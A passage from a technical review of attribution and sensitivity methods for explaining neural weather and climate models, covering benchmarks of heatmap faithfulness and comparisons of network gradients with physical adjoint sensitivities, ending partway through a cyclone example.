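Grad-CAM explains an image network using one of its later convolutional layers. Such a layer holds a set of small maps *Aᵏ*, each showing where the network has detected a certain pattern. The method averages the gradient of the output over the *Z* positions in each map, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps, and discards negative values:

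$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The analyst then stretches the result to the size of the input. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that these maps look smoother than those from integrated gradients. The smoothness comes largely from the coarse layer and the stretching, so it doesn't show that the maps are more faithful to the model. Grad-CAM also produces one map for all the input variables, so a forecaster cannot tell whether the wind or the humidity at the highlighted place mattered.

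Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn say that Grad-CAM requires a fully connected layer and so does not apply to typical networks that turn one image into another, although software may return a heatmap anyway. The formula can be calculated without such a layer, but averaging the gradient over the whole map makes little sense when the target is one pixel that depends only on its surroundings.

### Two cases from meteorology

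An early success with attribution maps came from GREMLIN, a network that Hilburn and colleagues built in 2020 to estimate radar images where there is no radar. It used three infrared channels and a lightning map from the GOES-16 weather satellite, on a grid of 256 by 256 points spaced 3 km apart, to estimate the strongest radar echo in the column of air above each point. Infrared sensors detect mostly the tops of thick clouds, so it was not obvious how the network located the heavy rain underneath.

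The team chose one output pixel near strong lightning and applied LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. In all four input maps, including the infrared ones, the relevance was concentrated where lightning occurred. They then set the lightning map to zero and repeated the analysis. The relevance moved to places where the infrared temperature changed sharply, mainly the edges of clouds. Tests with many other images and pixels gave the same two patterns. Lightning tends to occur near strong updrafts, so it is a reasonable indicator of heavy rain.

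Saliency maps for the same network showed almost none of this. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report that, for practically every image, the maps indicated that adding lightning nearby was the most efficient way to strengthen the echo. This was true of the network, but it did not show what the network relied on when there was no lightning.

Two experiments add to the heatmap evidence for GREMLIN's strategy. Hilburn and colleagues trained versions of the network that used only one pixel at a time. In one test case, a version with a single infrared channel detected none of the strong echoes, while a version that also used the surrounding pixels detected 24% of them. They also fed the full network more than 45,000 artificial storm clouds and found that sharper edges produced stronger echoes. They advise reading LRP maps for overall trends rather than pixel by pixel.

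*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible fault in a global forecast network similar to GraphCast, with grid points 1.5 degrees apart. It applies integrated gradients to two six-hour forecasts for a single grid point during Hurricane Laura's move inland over Louisiana in August 2020. The temperature forecast was accurate, and most of the credit went to the temperature near that point six hours earlier. The rain forecast was poor, and its credit was spread thinly over many fields, with the most going to temperature and pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere and little or none to moisture and wind.

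Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that at this coarse resolution the network falls back on a correlation between rain and the large-scale circulation. They offer this as a hypothesis for developers to test. Their own results cannot confirm it or rule it out, because they compared a bad rain forecast with a good temperature forecast. If attribution is spread just as thinly in the network's good rain forecasts, the thin spread does not explain why this one failed.

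## Benchmark tests of attribution maps

Meteorologists usually judge an attribution map by whether it highlights the features a forecaster would look at. This tests whether the map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to what the network computed. An expert who has only the map cannot tell whether an odd patch is noise from the explanation method or a flaw in what the network learned.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give the example of a photograph of a cat. An attribution map that highlights the ears or nose looks sensible to people, but that does not prove the network used those features. Without an objective standard, researchers can also favour the methods and examples whose maps they like.

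Researchers can test attribution maps on an artificial problem with a known answer. They write down a formula, compute its output for many artificial inputs, and train a network on the results until it almost reproduces the formula. The formula gives the true contribution of every input, so they can compare each method's map with the true contributions.

### An artificial ocean

The inputs in this benchmark imitate monthly maps of sea-surface temperature. Each map has 458 points on a ten-degree grid, and each value is a departure from the normal temperature for the month. The team drew a million maps at random, using the correlations between points found in real observations. The output is a sum of local functions:

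$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each function *Cᵢ* depends only on the temperature at point *i*. Its graph consists of straight segments with random slopes, so its value may change strongly with warming and hardly at all with cooling. Neighbouring points have similar functions, and every function is zero at the normal temperature. The true attribution of point *i* relative to a map of normal temperatures is therefore *Cᵢ(xᵢ)*.

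The team trained a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the values from the layer below, on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained just over 99% of the variance in the output. A linear regression explained 65%, so the formula is far from linear. Each explanation's score is the correlation between its map and the true one across the 458 points, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

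Integrated gradients, input times gradient, occlusion and the z-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) averaged about 0.8. The gradient and the smoothed gradient averaged almost zero. These two methods measure sensitivity, but the benchmark compares every map with attributions, so their low scores do not mean they map sensitivity poorly.

The 0.8 correlation depends as much on the network as on the methods. In a sum like this one, setting a single point to zero removes exactly *Cᵢ(xᵢ)*, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give the same value. Both methods would therefore score 1, apart from small numerical errors, if the network matched the formula exactly. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and the formula. In one example, the formula gives 0.066 and the network gives 0.080. When the team applied input times gradient to the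 linear regression instead of the network, the average correlation fell to about 0.55.

The formula also has no interactions between inputs. This makes the task easy, because the attribution methods never have to divide credit between inputs that act together, as moisture and ascent may do when real rain forms.

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 did worse. In an example with a positive output, it gave the whole Atlantic positive relevance, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. This rule inevitably loses some information about sign. It was more surprising that the rule highlighted regions that had lowered the output at all, since it counts only positive contributions within each layer. It left such regions out for a linear model, but in the nonlinear network its maps matched the ground truth better when Mamalakis and colleagues ignored the signs of the true contributions than when they set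 the negative ones to zero.

This matters for GREMLIN, the network that estimates radar images from satellite data, because its developers used the same rule. Relevance was concentrated around lightning, but the developers needed their other evidence to tell whether lightning strengthened or weakened the estimated echo.

### Frames and atmospheric rivers

In a benchmark for convolutional networks that Mamalakis and colleagues published in 2022, a network has to tell whether circular or square frames cover more of a 65-by-65-pixel image. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 new ones correctly. An attribution map explaining the answer "squares" should show every pixel in a square frame counting for that answer and every pixel in a circular frame counting against it, relative to a blank image.

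| Method | Ocean maps, correlation with truth | Frames, correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, LRP z-rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 | – |
| DeepSHAP | – | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.58 (one example, ignoring signs) | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP composite | – | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP composite with flat rule | – | about 0.7 |

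The figures for the frames come from a few example images. The team reports that the composite rule also ranked first, and the α = 1, β = 0 rule last, across many images, but does not include those results.

Gradient shattering explains part of the drop for integrated gradients and input times gradient, since both are affected by noise in the gradients. The α = 1, β = 0 rule avoids the noise but gives circles and squares the same sign. The composite rule combines the smoothness of that rule with the z-rule's ability to distinguish the signs.

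The composite rule still fails in the shifted version of the test, where the frames have a value of zero. Most methods assigned no attribution to the bodies of the frames in this version, but the maps from some methods, including DeepSHAP and the composite with the flat rule, changed little. Integrated gradients failed only because the team kept its baseline at zero. If they had also lowered the baseline to −1, the calculation would have been identical to the original. Input times gradient has no baseline setting to adjust.

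The same paper applies the methods to a more realistic task, for which the correct attribution is unknown. Experts had marked atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour, on maps from 456 days of a climate simulation. The team cut each map into six pieces and trained a network on 2,370 of them to classify each as containing no river, one, or at least two. Its inputs were the water vapour in the air column and the two wind components about 1.5 km up. It classified 62% of the 366 test pieces correctly.

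The experts' outlines cannot serve as the true attribution, because the network may use information outside the rivers. For one piece with two rivers, the gradient, smoothed gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and z-rule all gave maps too noisy to interpret. This network was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames. The composite rule and DeepSHAP highlighted two wind patterns associated with the rivers. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network based its decision on these patterns, which may make the network more trustworthy.

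The frames give some support to their preference for these two methods. But in the last step, an expert again approves a map because it looks right, and the map is for one piece that the network classified correctly. The network was wrong about 38% of the time, and a map of one correct classification reveals little about why it made those errors.

### Randomising the network

Nobody knows the true attributions for a working weather network, so researchers also test for properties that a faithful map should have. One is that the map should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. They also trained a network to memorise images with shuffled labels, and it got more than 95%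 of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones.

Maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network.

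With integrated gradients and input times gradient, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the team randomised the top layers. The outline of a bird, however, remained visible after the team had randomised many layers, because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird. The outline of a hurricane could easily persist in a weather map in the same way, since a field containing a hurricane tends to produce a map containing one when multiplied by almost any gradient. A forecaster may take this as evidence that the network has recognised the storm.

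A method that fails the test on one task can pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks trained to identify one of two objects in an image. Guided backpropagation passed, and its maps concentrated on the object that determined the answer. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map of meaningless noise would also pass if it depended on the weights.

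### Five properties of climate maps

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied randomisation and four other checks in climate science. They took 40 simulations of 1920 to 2080 from one climate model and trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to identify the decade of an annual temperature map. When used to explain the same network's prediction for the 2068 map, DeepSHAP and the LRP z-rule gave some regions opposite signs.

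The team converted each result to a skill score of the kind meteorologists use for forecasts:

$$S = \frac{q - q_{\text{random}}}{q_{\text{perfect}} - q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *q* is the method's result on a check, and the other two values are the results of a random map and a perfect one. A skill of 0 means the method does no better than a random map. The table gives the results for the fully connected network.

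| Property | What the check measures | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How little the map changes after slight noise in the input | 0.85–0.93 for all methods |
| Faithfulness | How much the prediction changes when the analyst replaces the pixels with most credit | At most about 0.6; z-rule, input times gradient and integrated gradients best |
| Randomisation | How much the map changes when the analyst disturbs the weights | 0.58–0.99; sensitivity methods best |
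| Complexity | How far the credit is concentrated in a few pixels | At most 0.47; attribution methods best |
| Localisation | How much of the highest credit falls in a region chosen beforehand | At most 0.33; α = 1, β = 0 rule best |

Attribution methods score better on faithfulness and sensitivity methods on randomisation, partly because of what they calculate. The faithfulness test replaces pixels to measure their contribution, which sensitivity methods are not designed to measure, as Bommer and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying by the input helps attribution methods on this test, but it also keeps part of the map fixed when the randomisation test changes the model's weights.

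Localisation scores measure how well an attribution map matches what experts expect. Bommer and colleagues chose a patch of the North Atlantic that is known to cool in these simulations, and scored maps higher for highlighting it. The scores were low, which could mean that the maps are poor or that the network relies on other regions. Bommer and colleagues suggest that the size or location of their region was not the best choice.

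The two networks gave similar results for faithfulness and randomisation but not for the other properties. The α = 1, β = 0 rule was best on localisation for the fully connected network but second worst for the convolutional one. The composite rule was the most robust for the convolutional network but less faithful than most other attribution methods. In the frames benchmark, which also used a convolutional network, the composite rule matched the truth best. The two studies used different tasks and tests, so neither result refutes the other, but a developer cannot assume that a ranking from one study will hold for a new network.

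For their fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues would choose the z-rule and add a sensitivity method to show other aspects of the decision. They prefer this kind of evaluation partly because they doubt that benchmarks can supply a true explanation. A trained network only approximates the benchmark's formula, and mathematically different methods may each imply a different correct answer.

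Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set the weights of a small image classifier by hand to remove the gap between network and formula. The network recognises patterns and combines them with logical rules such as "A and B" or "A or B". Guided backpropagation did fairly well at finding pixels that counted for the answer. With pixels weighted by their credit, about 70% of what it marked was correct, compared with 44% for pixels that counted against the answer.

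Even when every weight in the network is known, the correct attribution depends on a choice about how to assign credit. When A and B are both present and either alone would be enough, Brandt and colleagues divide the credit between them, whereas occlusion gives neither any credit, as with the two storm cells.

### Why robustness can mislead

The robustness check penalises a method for giving similar inputs different explanations, even when those explanations are correct. In the earlier tornado example, where the probability stops rising at a rotation of 1, the gradient is exactly 1 at a rotation of 0.99 and exactly 0 at 1.01. The explanation changes 50 times as much as the input, so one of the checks that Bommer and colleagues used would penalise it heavily. A method that returned the same map for every storm would get a perfect robustness score.

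Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual measures largely ignore how much the model's output changes between the two inputs. A poor score may therefore reflect a weakness in the network rather than in the explanation method.

In a chaotic system, a small change in the input should sometimes change the output a lot. Higgs and colleagues, who derive their reference explanations from a system's own equations, show this for the Lorenz-63 system. Across most of either wing of its butterfly-shaped set of states, slightly different starting points lead to similar forecasts. Near the centre, tiny changes in two of the three variables can lead to very different forecasts. If two nearly identical weather maps lead to different storm tracks, a faithful method has to explain the two forecasts differently.

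Attribution maps can also change noticeably when the forecast barely changes. In the Paris rain example from *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, noise in the upper-level wind changed the prediction by only about 1% but visibly altered the gradient map. The paper finds that the noise shifts the highlighted areas across the map, and shifts them more when the model takes several forecast steps. One cause is max pooling, a common type of layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. The gradient flows back only to the point that value came from, so a little noise can send it to a neighbouring point.

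A point-by-point comparison of maps counts a slightly shifted patch as two errors, one at its old location and one at its new location. Forecast verification has the same problem when a rain band is forecast slightly out of place. The noise is also unrealistic because, unlike real wind, it varies independently from one grid point to the next.

### Why deletion can mislead

Deletion tests remove the pixels that an attribution map credits most and measure how much the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should change rapidly as pixels are removed. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that these tests can only rank methods against one another, because even the best method tried may cause a much smaller drop than the best possible choice of pixels would.

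Deletion also shares two weaknesses with occlusion. The network may respond to the edges of the hole, and the replacement value acts as a baseline. Filling the hole with zeros tends to favour methods that measure attribution from zero, even if the user wants a different baseline.

The remove-and-retrain test avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on the damaged images. However, the new network can recover the temperature at a missing point from its neighbours, so the test measures how replaceable the information is, just as refitting a model after removing a predictor does.

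*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Two of them measure how far the output drops when the top inputs are removed and how far it drops when only those inputs are kept. Another checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients and other complete methods pass automatically. A report of "high faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the measure.

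### Ten networks, one formula

Correlated inputs can make an attribution map misleading in two ways. The attribution method may misrepresent the network, or the network may have learned a rule that differs from the true one but works equally well because neighbouring points carry the same information. In the second case, the map is faithful to the network but still a poor guide to the weather.

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) extended the ocean benchmark to try to separate the two. They used 460 ocean points and made nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations. For each version, they created training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million maps, and trained ten networks on each set from different random starting weights. They explained the resulting 360 networks with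 the gradient, input times gradient and KernelSHAP.

Contrary to the team's expectation, stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement with the truth. With 1,000 training maps, agreement at first rose, probably because smoother maps made the task easier. The spread in agreement grew, with some attribution maps matching the truth very well and others badly, even though the networks had learned from the same data.

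The spread widened sharply in the sixth version. By the paper's formula, two points that started out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.94 in that version, so nearly the whole ocean warms and cools together. Neighbouring points on a fine weather grid may be that strongly correlated, but points on opposite sides of the world are not. The benchmark therefore shows that the effect exists, but not how large it is for a real forecast model.

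Krell and colleagues argue that the spread comes mainly from differences between the networks. They base this partly on two faithfulness measures that hardly changed as correlation increased. One of these measures sets 50 random points to zero, which creates very unrealistic maps when the ocean is strongly correlated, so its result is weak evidence. The results from networks trained on a million maps are more convincing, because their attribution maps stayed close to the truth even with the strongest correlations. That would be hard to explain if correlation had made the methods themselves unreliable.

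Averaging grid points into two-by-two blocks substantially increased the agreement between SHAP and the truth. Apparently the networks relied on the same regions but differed in how much they used each neighbouring point. Each point on this grid covers about ten degrees, though, so a block is about 2,000 km across near the equator. A two-by-two block on a fine regional grid would be much smaller than a storm, and averaging over it might not help as much.

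Applying SHAP to whole blocks gave almost the same result as adding up the values of the individual points, as it should for a formula without interactions. The two did not agree for FogNet, the coastal fog model. Krell and colleagues report that explanations at different scales could give opposite descriptions of its behaviour. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* therefore recommends comparing several groupings, because differences between them can reveal the scale of the patterns the network uses.

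The experiment also suggests a check for real networks. The more closely the ten networks' maps for an input agreed with one another, the closer they were to the truth, in a roughly linear relationship. A developer can train several copies of a storm model and treat disagreement between their maps as a warning against drawing physical conclusions from any one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right, because all the copies may share a fault in the data or the explanation method. If forecasters use only one copy, its map may still correctly explain the forecasts they see, even if it differs from the other copies' maps.

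### From a benchmark to a real weather network

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it in images of only circles and squares, nobody should rely on it to separate the processes that strengthen a storm from those that weaken it.

A high score means only that the method recovered the contributions for one formula, one kind of network and one baseline, usually with far more training data than meteorologists have. The ocean benchmark used 900,000 training maps, while the atmospheric-river network had 2,370 pieces. With so little data, a network may learn a relationship far from the true one, and even a perfect explanation method would then give a map that differs from the physics.

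A developer can come closest to a relevant test by building a benchmark around the real model, with the same architecture, similar correlations and as many training cases as the real data provide. This is feasible for an image network that estimates hail or lightning. A benchmark for a global model would take much more computing, and its formula would need features that the artificial ocean and the frames both lack, such as winds that carry moisture between grid points and forecasts that become the input for the next step.

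## Whether accurate forecast models respond to their inputs as the physics does

The gradient is the easiest explanation of a learned weather model to compare with established physics, because meteorologists have long used adjoints to calculate the same quantity for physics-based models.

### The gradient as an adjoint sensitivity

To find out what a cyclone forecast depends on, a meteorologist can change the starting conditions, rerun the model and compare the forecasts. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, points out that each rerun gives the effect of only one change, and that moving the change by a few grid points can sometimes alter the result completely. An adjoint computes the sensitivity of one chosen forecast quantity *J*, such as the cyclone's strength, to every input in a single backward pass.

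The backward pass is possible because a forecast model is a long sequence of simple steps. If a step turns the numbers *aⱼ* into the numbers *bₖ*, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial b_k}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_k}$$

The adjoint applies the chain rule to each step of the forecast, from the last step back to the initial conditions. Backpropagation applies the same rule to the layers of a neural network, so the gradient of a learned forecast model is its adjoint sensitivity.

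Errico's example is a 24-hour forecast of a cyclone that deepened explosively in February 1982, where *J* is the average rotation of the lower atmosphere around the storm. The adjoint showed that changing the temperature by 1 K at the point where *J* is most sensitive to temperature would have nine times the effect of changing the wind by 1 metre per second at the point where *J* is most sensitive to wind. To check the adjoint, Errico changed the low-level humidity by up to 1 gram per kilogram over a region 2,000 km wide, raising it where the sensitivity was positive and lowering it where it was negative. The adjoint predicted that *J* would rise by 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ per second, and the full model gave 1.04 × 10⁻⁵. An adjoint is a straight-line approximation, so it works only for small changes and short forecasts. Many adjoints also leave out some of the heating processes.

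Comparing a gradient with an adjoint helps to separate two questions: whether the gradient map shows how the learned model responds to its inputs, and whether the model responds as the atmosphere would. An analyst can check the first by making a small change to the input and rerunning the model. A correctly calculated gradient passes this check if the change is small enough. Answering the second question requires evidence from outside the model.

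Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues, in *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, started from the idea that if a network accurately emulates part of a weather model, differentiating the network gives the adjoint of that part. This holds only if accurate output comes with accurate derivatives. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, examined the adjoints of two global models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM. When a learned model's adjoint is compared with a physics-based model's, a mismatch may only reflect differences in the models' resolution, variables or starting conditions. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using simplified systems, in which the training data and the reference sensitivities come from the same equations.

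### Three references for the Lorenz system

Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

They trained a small network to forecast all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, an interval that a conventional solver covers in 25 steps. On test data, the network explained 99.99% of the variance (R² = 0.9999).

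The team then calculated how the equations respond to small changes, without using the network. They put these derivatives into the formulas for the gradient, input times gradient, and integrated gradients, which gave a physical reference for each kind of explanation.

The term *xy* in the third equation shows why one reference is not enough. If *x* is −5 and *y* is −8, the term is 40.

| Calculation | Result for *x* | Result for *y* |
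|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −8 | −5 |
| Input times gradient | 40 | 40 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 20 | 20 |

The gradient is negative because raising either value slightly would lower the product. The attributions are positive because both values help make the product larger than zero. An analyst who compared the attributions with an adjoint would find the wrong sign and size, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the method.

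The seven methods that Higgs and colleagues tested fell into three families, each matching a different physical reference. The gradient matched the physical derivative. Input times gradient and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) matched the derivative multiplied by the state. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values matched the derivative averaged along a path from the baseline. Ignoring signs, the methods' values had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own family's reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The higher range excludes LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which resembled the rest of its family much less closely.

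Sign agreement was a weaker test, with scores of 0.90 to 1.00 for matched references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones. So an explanation having mostly the physically expected signs is limited evidence that its values are right.

### How a wrong sensitivity can give a good forecast

The network's explanations agreed poorly with the physical references on the stable wings of the Lorenz butterfly, where its forecasts were best, and better in the unstable corridor between the wings.

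Higgs and colleagues measured this by calculating how much more the equations stretch a small disturbance in one direction than in another. Where this ratio was higher, explanation errors were lower for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors tended to be higher, but that correlation was only 0.23. Across the system, explanations therefore tend to be worst where forecasts are best, but this will not hold at every point.

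A network can respond wrongly to its inputs in stable regions and still forecast accurately, because the wrong response adds very little error there. Suppose an input typically varies by 0.1. In a stable region, the output should rise by 0.1 per unit of input, but the network has learned a fall of 0.1. The forecast error is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. In an unstable region where the output should rise by 10 per unit, the same mistake in sign would cause an error of 2. Training reduces the largest forecast errors first, so a network is far more likely to keep the wrong sign in the stable region.

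The comparison measured the pattern of the sensitivities and ignored their overall strength, so a small error counts heavily where all the true sensitivities are weak. Such errors matter little for the forecast, but they can make a heatmap very misleading. If the software scales the colours to the map's own largest value, a weak, wrong pattern will look as definite as a strong, correct one.

Correlated inputs are another reason sensitivities are undetermined. In the SHAP example, two models gave different weights to two identical measures of instability but made the same forecast for every real storm. One model's sensitivity to the second measure was 0.5 and the other's was 0. Forecast scores on real storms cannot show which sensitivity is physically right. The effects of neighbouring points on a weather map are often nearly as hard to separate.

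### Four networks trained on the same convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, ran a similar test on a simulated fluid. The fluid lies between a warm bottom plate and a cold top plate, so warm plumes rise and cold ones sink. The simulation covers a two-dimensional slice with 128 by 64 grid points. Its software also provides an adjoint that matches the simulation exactly.

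The team trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, with the same loss function and optimiser. Two of them, FNO and AFNO, represent the fields as sums of waves. The other two, Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB, use attention, which weights the influence of different parts of the field on one another. On 20 new simulations, every network's average forecast error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true fields for 100 steps.

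For the sensitivity test, *J* was the average temperature in a small box after 20 steps. In the paper's example, the adjoint traced this temperature back to a long, narrow band along the edge of a plume that later moved into the box. IFactFormer-RB reproduced the band. Swin Transformer broke it into positive and negative patches, exaggerated the values near the box, and showed little sensitivity along much of the plume's path.

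Chen and colleagues compared each network's sensitivity map with the adjoint's using two measures. Relative error is the size of the difference between the two maps divided by the size of the adjoint's map. Cosine similarity compares only the patterns, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| Network | Forecast rank | Mean relative error of sensitivities | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
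| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

On average, three of the four networks had a relative error above 1, which is the error of a map showing no sensitivity anywhere. Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its sensitivities matched the adjoint no better than those of FNO, the least accurate forecaster. The same pattern held for other target boxes and longer forecasts.

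Chen and colleagues addressed both questions about faithfulness in a further experiment, which added the same disturbances to the starting states of the simulation and of each network. Each network's gradient predicted that network's own response well, so the maps were faithful to the models. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's by much more than the error of the adjoint's linear approximation, which means the networks had learned the wrong response. Swin Transformer was the least accurate of the four. Its single forecasts are good, but forecasters who used it to judge how uncertainty in the starting conditions affects the outcome would be misled.

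IFactFormer-RB was best at both forecasting and sensitivity, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Four networks are too few to show how closely they are related in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that some architectures preserve local pathways better than others, but they did not vary one design feature at a time, and differences in network size or in how training went could also explain the results.

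### El Niño forecasts without an adjoint

Most learned models have no matching adjoint, so Chen and colleagues tried indirect checks on CTEFNet, a network that uses twelve months of ocean and atmosphere maps to forecast the temperature of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific for the next two years. They averaged the sensitivities of its forecasts for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

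To check that the average did not depend on any one event, the researchers left out each event in turn, including the very strong El Niños of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16, and the main patterns remained. They then changed sea temperatures and winds in three ocean regions along patterns that had occurred, and the network's forecasts changed by about as much as its gradients predicted.

Finally, they compared the sensitivities with what oceanographers know about El Niño. From about nine months ahead, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific raised the forecast. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water move east. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the forecast, which agrees with earlier research on links between the two oceans.

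These checks are weaker than a comparison with an adjoint. All four convection networks passed the test of predicting their own responses, including the two whose sensitivities hardly resembled the physics. A pattern that recurs across events may be a consistent network error. Only the comparison with known El Niño behaviour uses evidence from outside the model, and it depends on expert judgement of what is plausible. Researchers have proposed El Niño precursors in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian Oceans, so the literature could offer some support for many different maps. Chen and colleagues accept that the agreement is not direct validation.

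### From simple systems to operational models

Higgs and colleagues describe Lorenz-63 as a best case for testing explanations, because its equations are known exactly and its states are easy to map. They note that nobody has yet tested whether explanations of operational models are also least physical where the models forecast best. Related work on global models offers mixed evidence.

In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between forecast skill and fidelity to the physics without using gradients. They searched ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for conditions that help predict how the high-altitude circulation around the Arctic will change over the next ten days. They then tested whether three learned global models reproduced 672 of these relationships. FengWu had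 the smallest temperature and wind errors at every lead time and matched the relationships best for the first three days, but it matched them worst by day ten. Pangu-Weather matched them best from day four onward. Some of the relationships involve conditions up to 30 days before the forecast starts, which the models do not receive as input, so a mismatch does not always mean that a model has learned the wrong dynamics.

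A learned model may forecast better because it departs from the physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances that start at small scales, in the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Tiny disturbances grew much too slowly in the 24-hour version, but its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the 1-hour version, where the growth was closer to that in a physics-based model.

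Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on data without the fast, small scales can learn their average effect without their rapid error growth. Experiments with a simpler chaotic system support this. Part of Pangu-Weather's loss of accuracy could also come from the larger number of steps, because the 1-hour version feeds its output back in 24 times for each day of the forecast. If the argument is right, a mismatch with an adjoint is not always a fault, and forcing a model to match could make its forecasts worse. The convection experiment gives some reason to doubt that this trade-off is inevitable, because its most accurate model also had the most physically realistic sensitivities.

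Two other studies found that learned global models respond realistically. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) ran a set of slightly different GraphCast forecasts over a month, regularly correcting them with real observations. The spread of the forecasts and the correlations between errors in different variables were comparable to those from a physics-based model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) searched for the disturbances that would most affect a five-day forecast of Typhoon Chanthu in FuXi, another learned model. These disturbances grew similarly in the physics-based model WRF.

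The size of the disturbances may explain much of the difference. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned and physics-based models behaved similarly when the initial disturbances were large but differently when they were tiny. A gradient describes the response to tiny changes, so a model could have an unphysical gradient and still respond sensibly to a realistic error in the starting conditions. An analyst can test this for a particular forecast by making a realistic change where the gradient is largest, then rerunning both the learned model and a physics-based one, much as Errico did with humidity.

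## Sensitivity maps of global AI weather models

A sensitivity map of a learned global model is the gradient of one forecast quantity with respect to the initial conditions at every location and height. Two research teams have compared such maps with adjoint sensitivities from physics-based models and reached almost opposite conclusions.

### Computing a map for one storm

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. They used SFNO, a learned global model that moves forward six hours at a time on a quarter-degree grid. The quantity they chose to explain was the average kinetic energy of the wind in a box over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours ahead:

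$$K = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_i^2+v_i^2\right)$$

Here *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the west–east and south–north winds at grid point *i*, and *N* is the number of points in the box. A 36-hour forecast takes six steps. If x₀ is the starting state and x₆ the state after the sixth step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial x_0} = \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_6}\,\frac{\partial x_6}{\partial x_5}\cdots\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_0}$$

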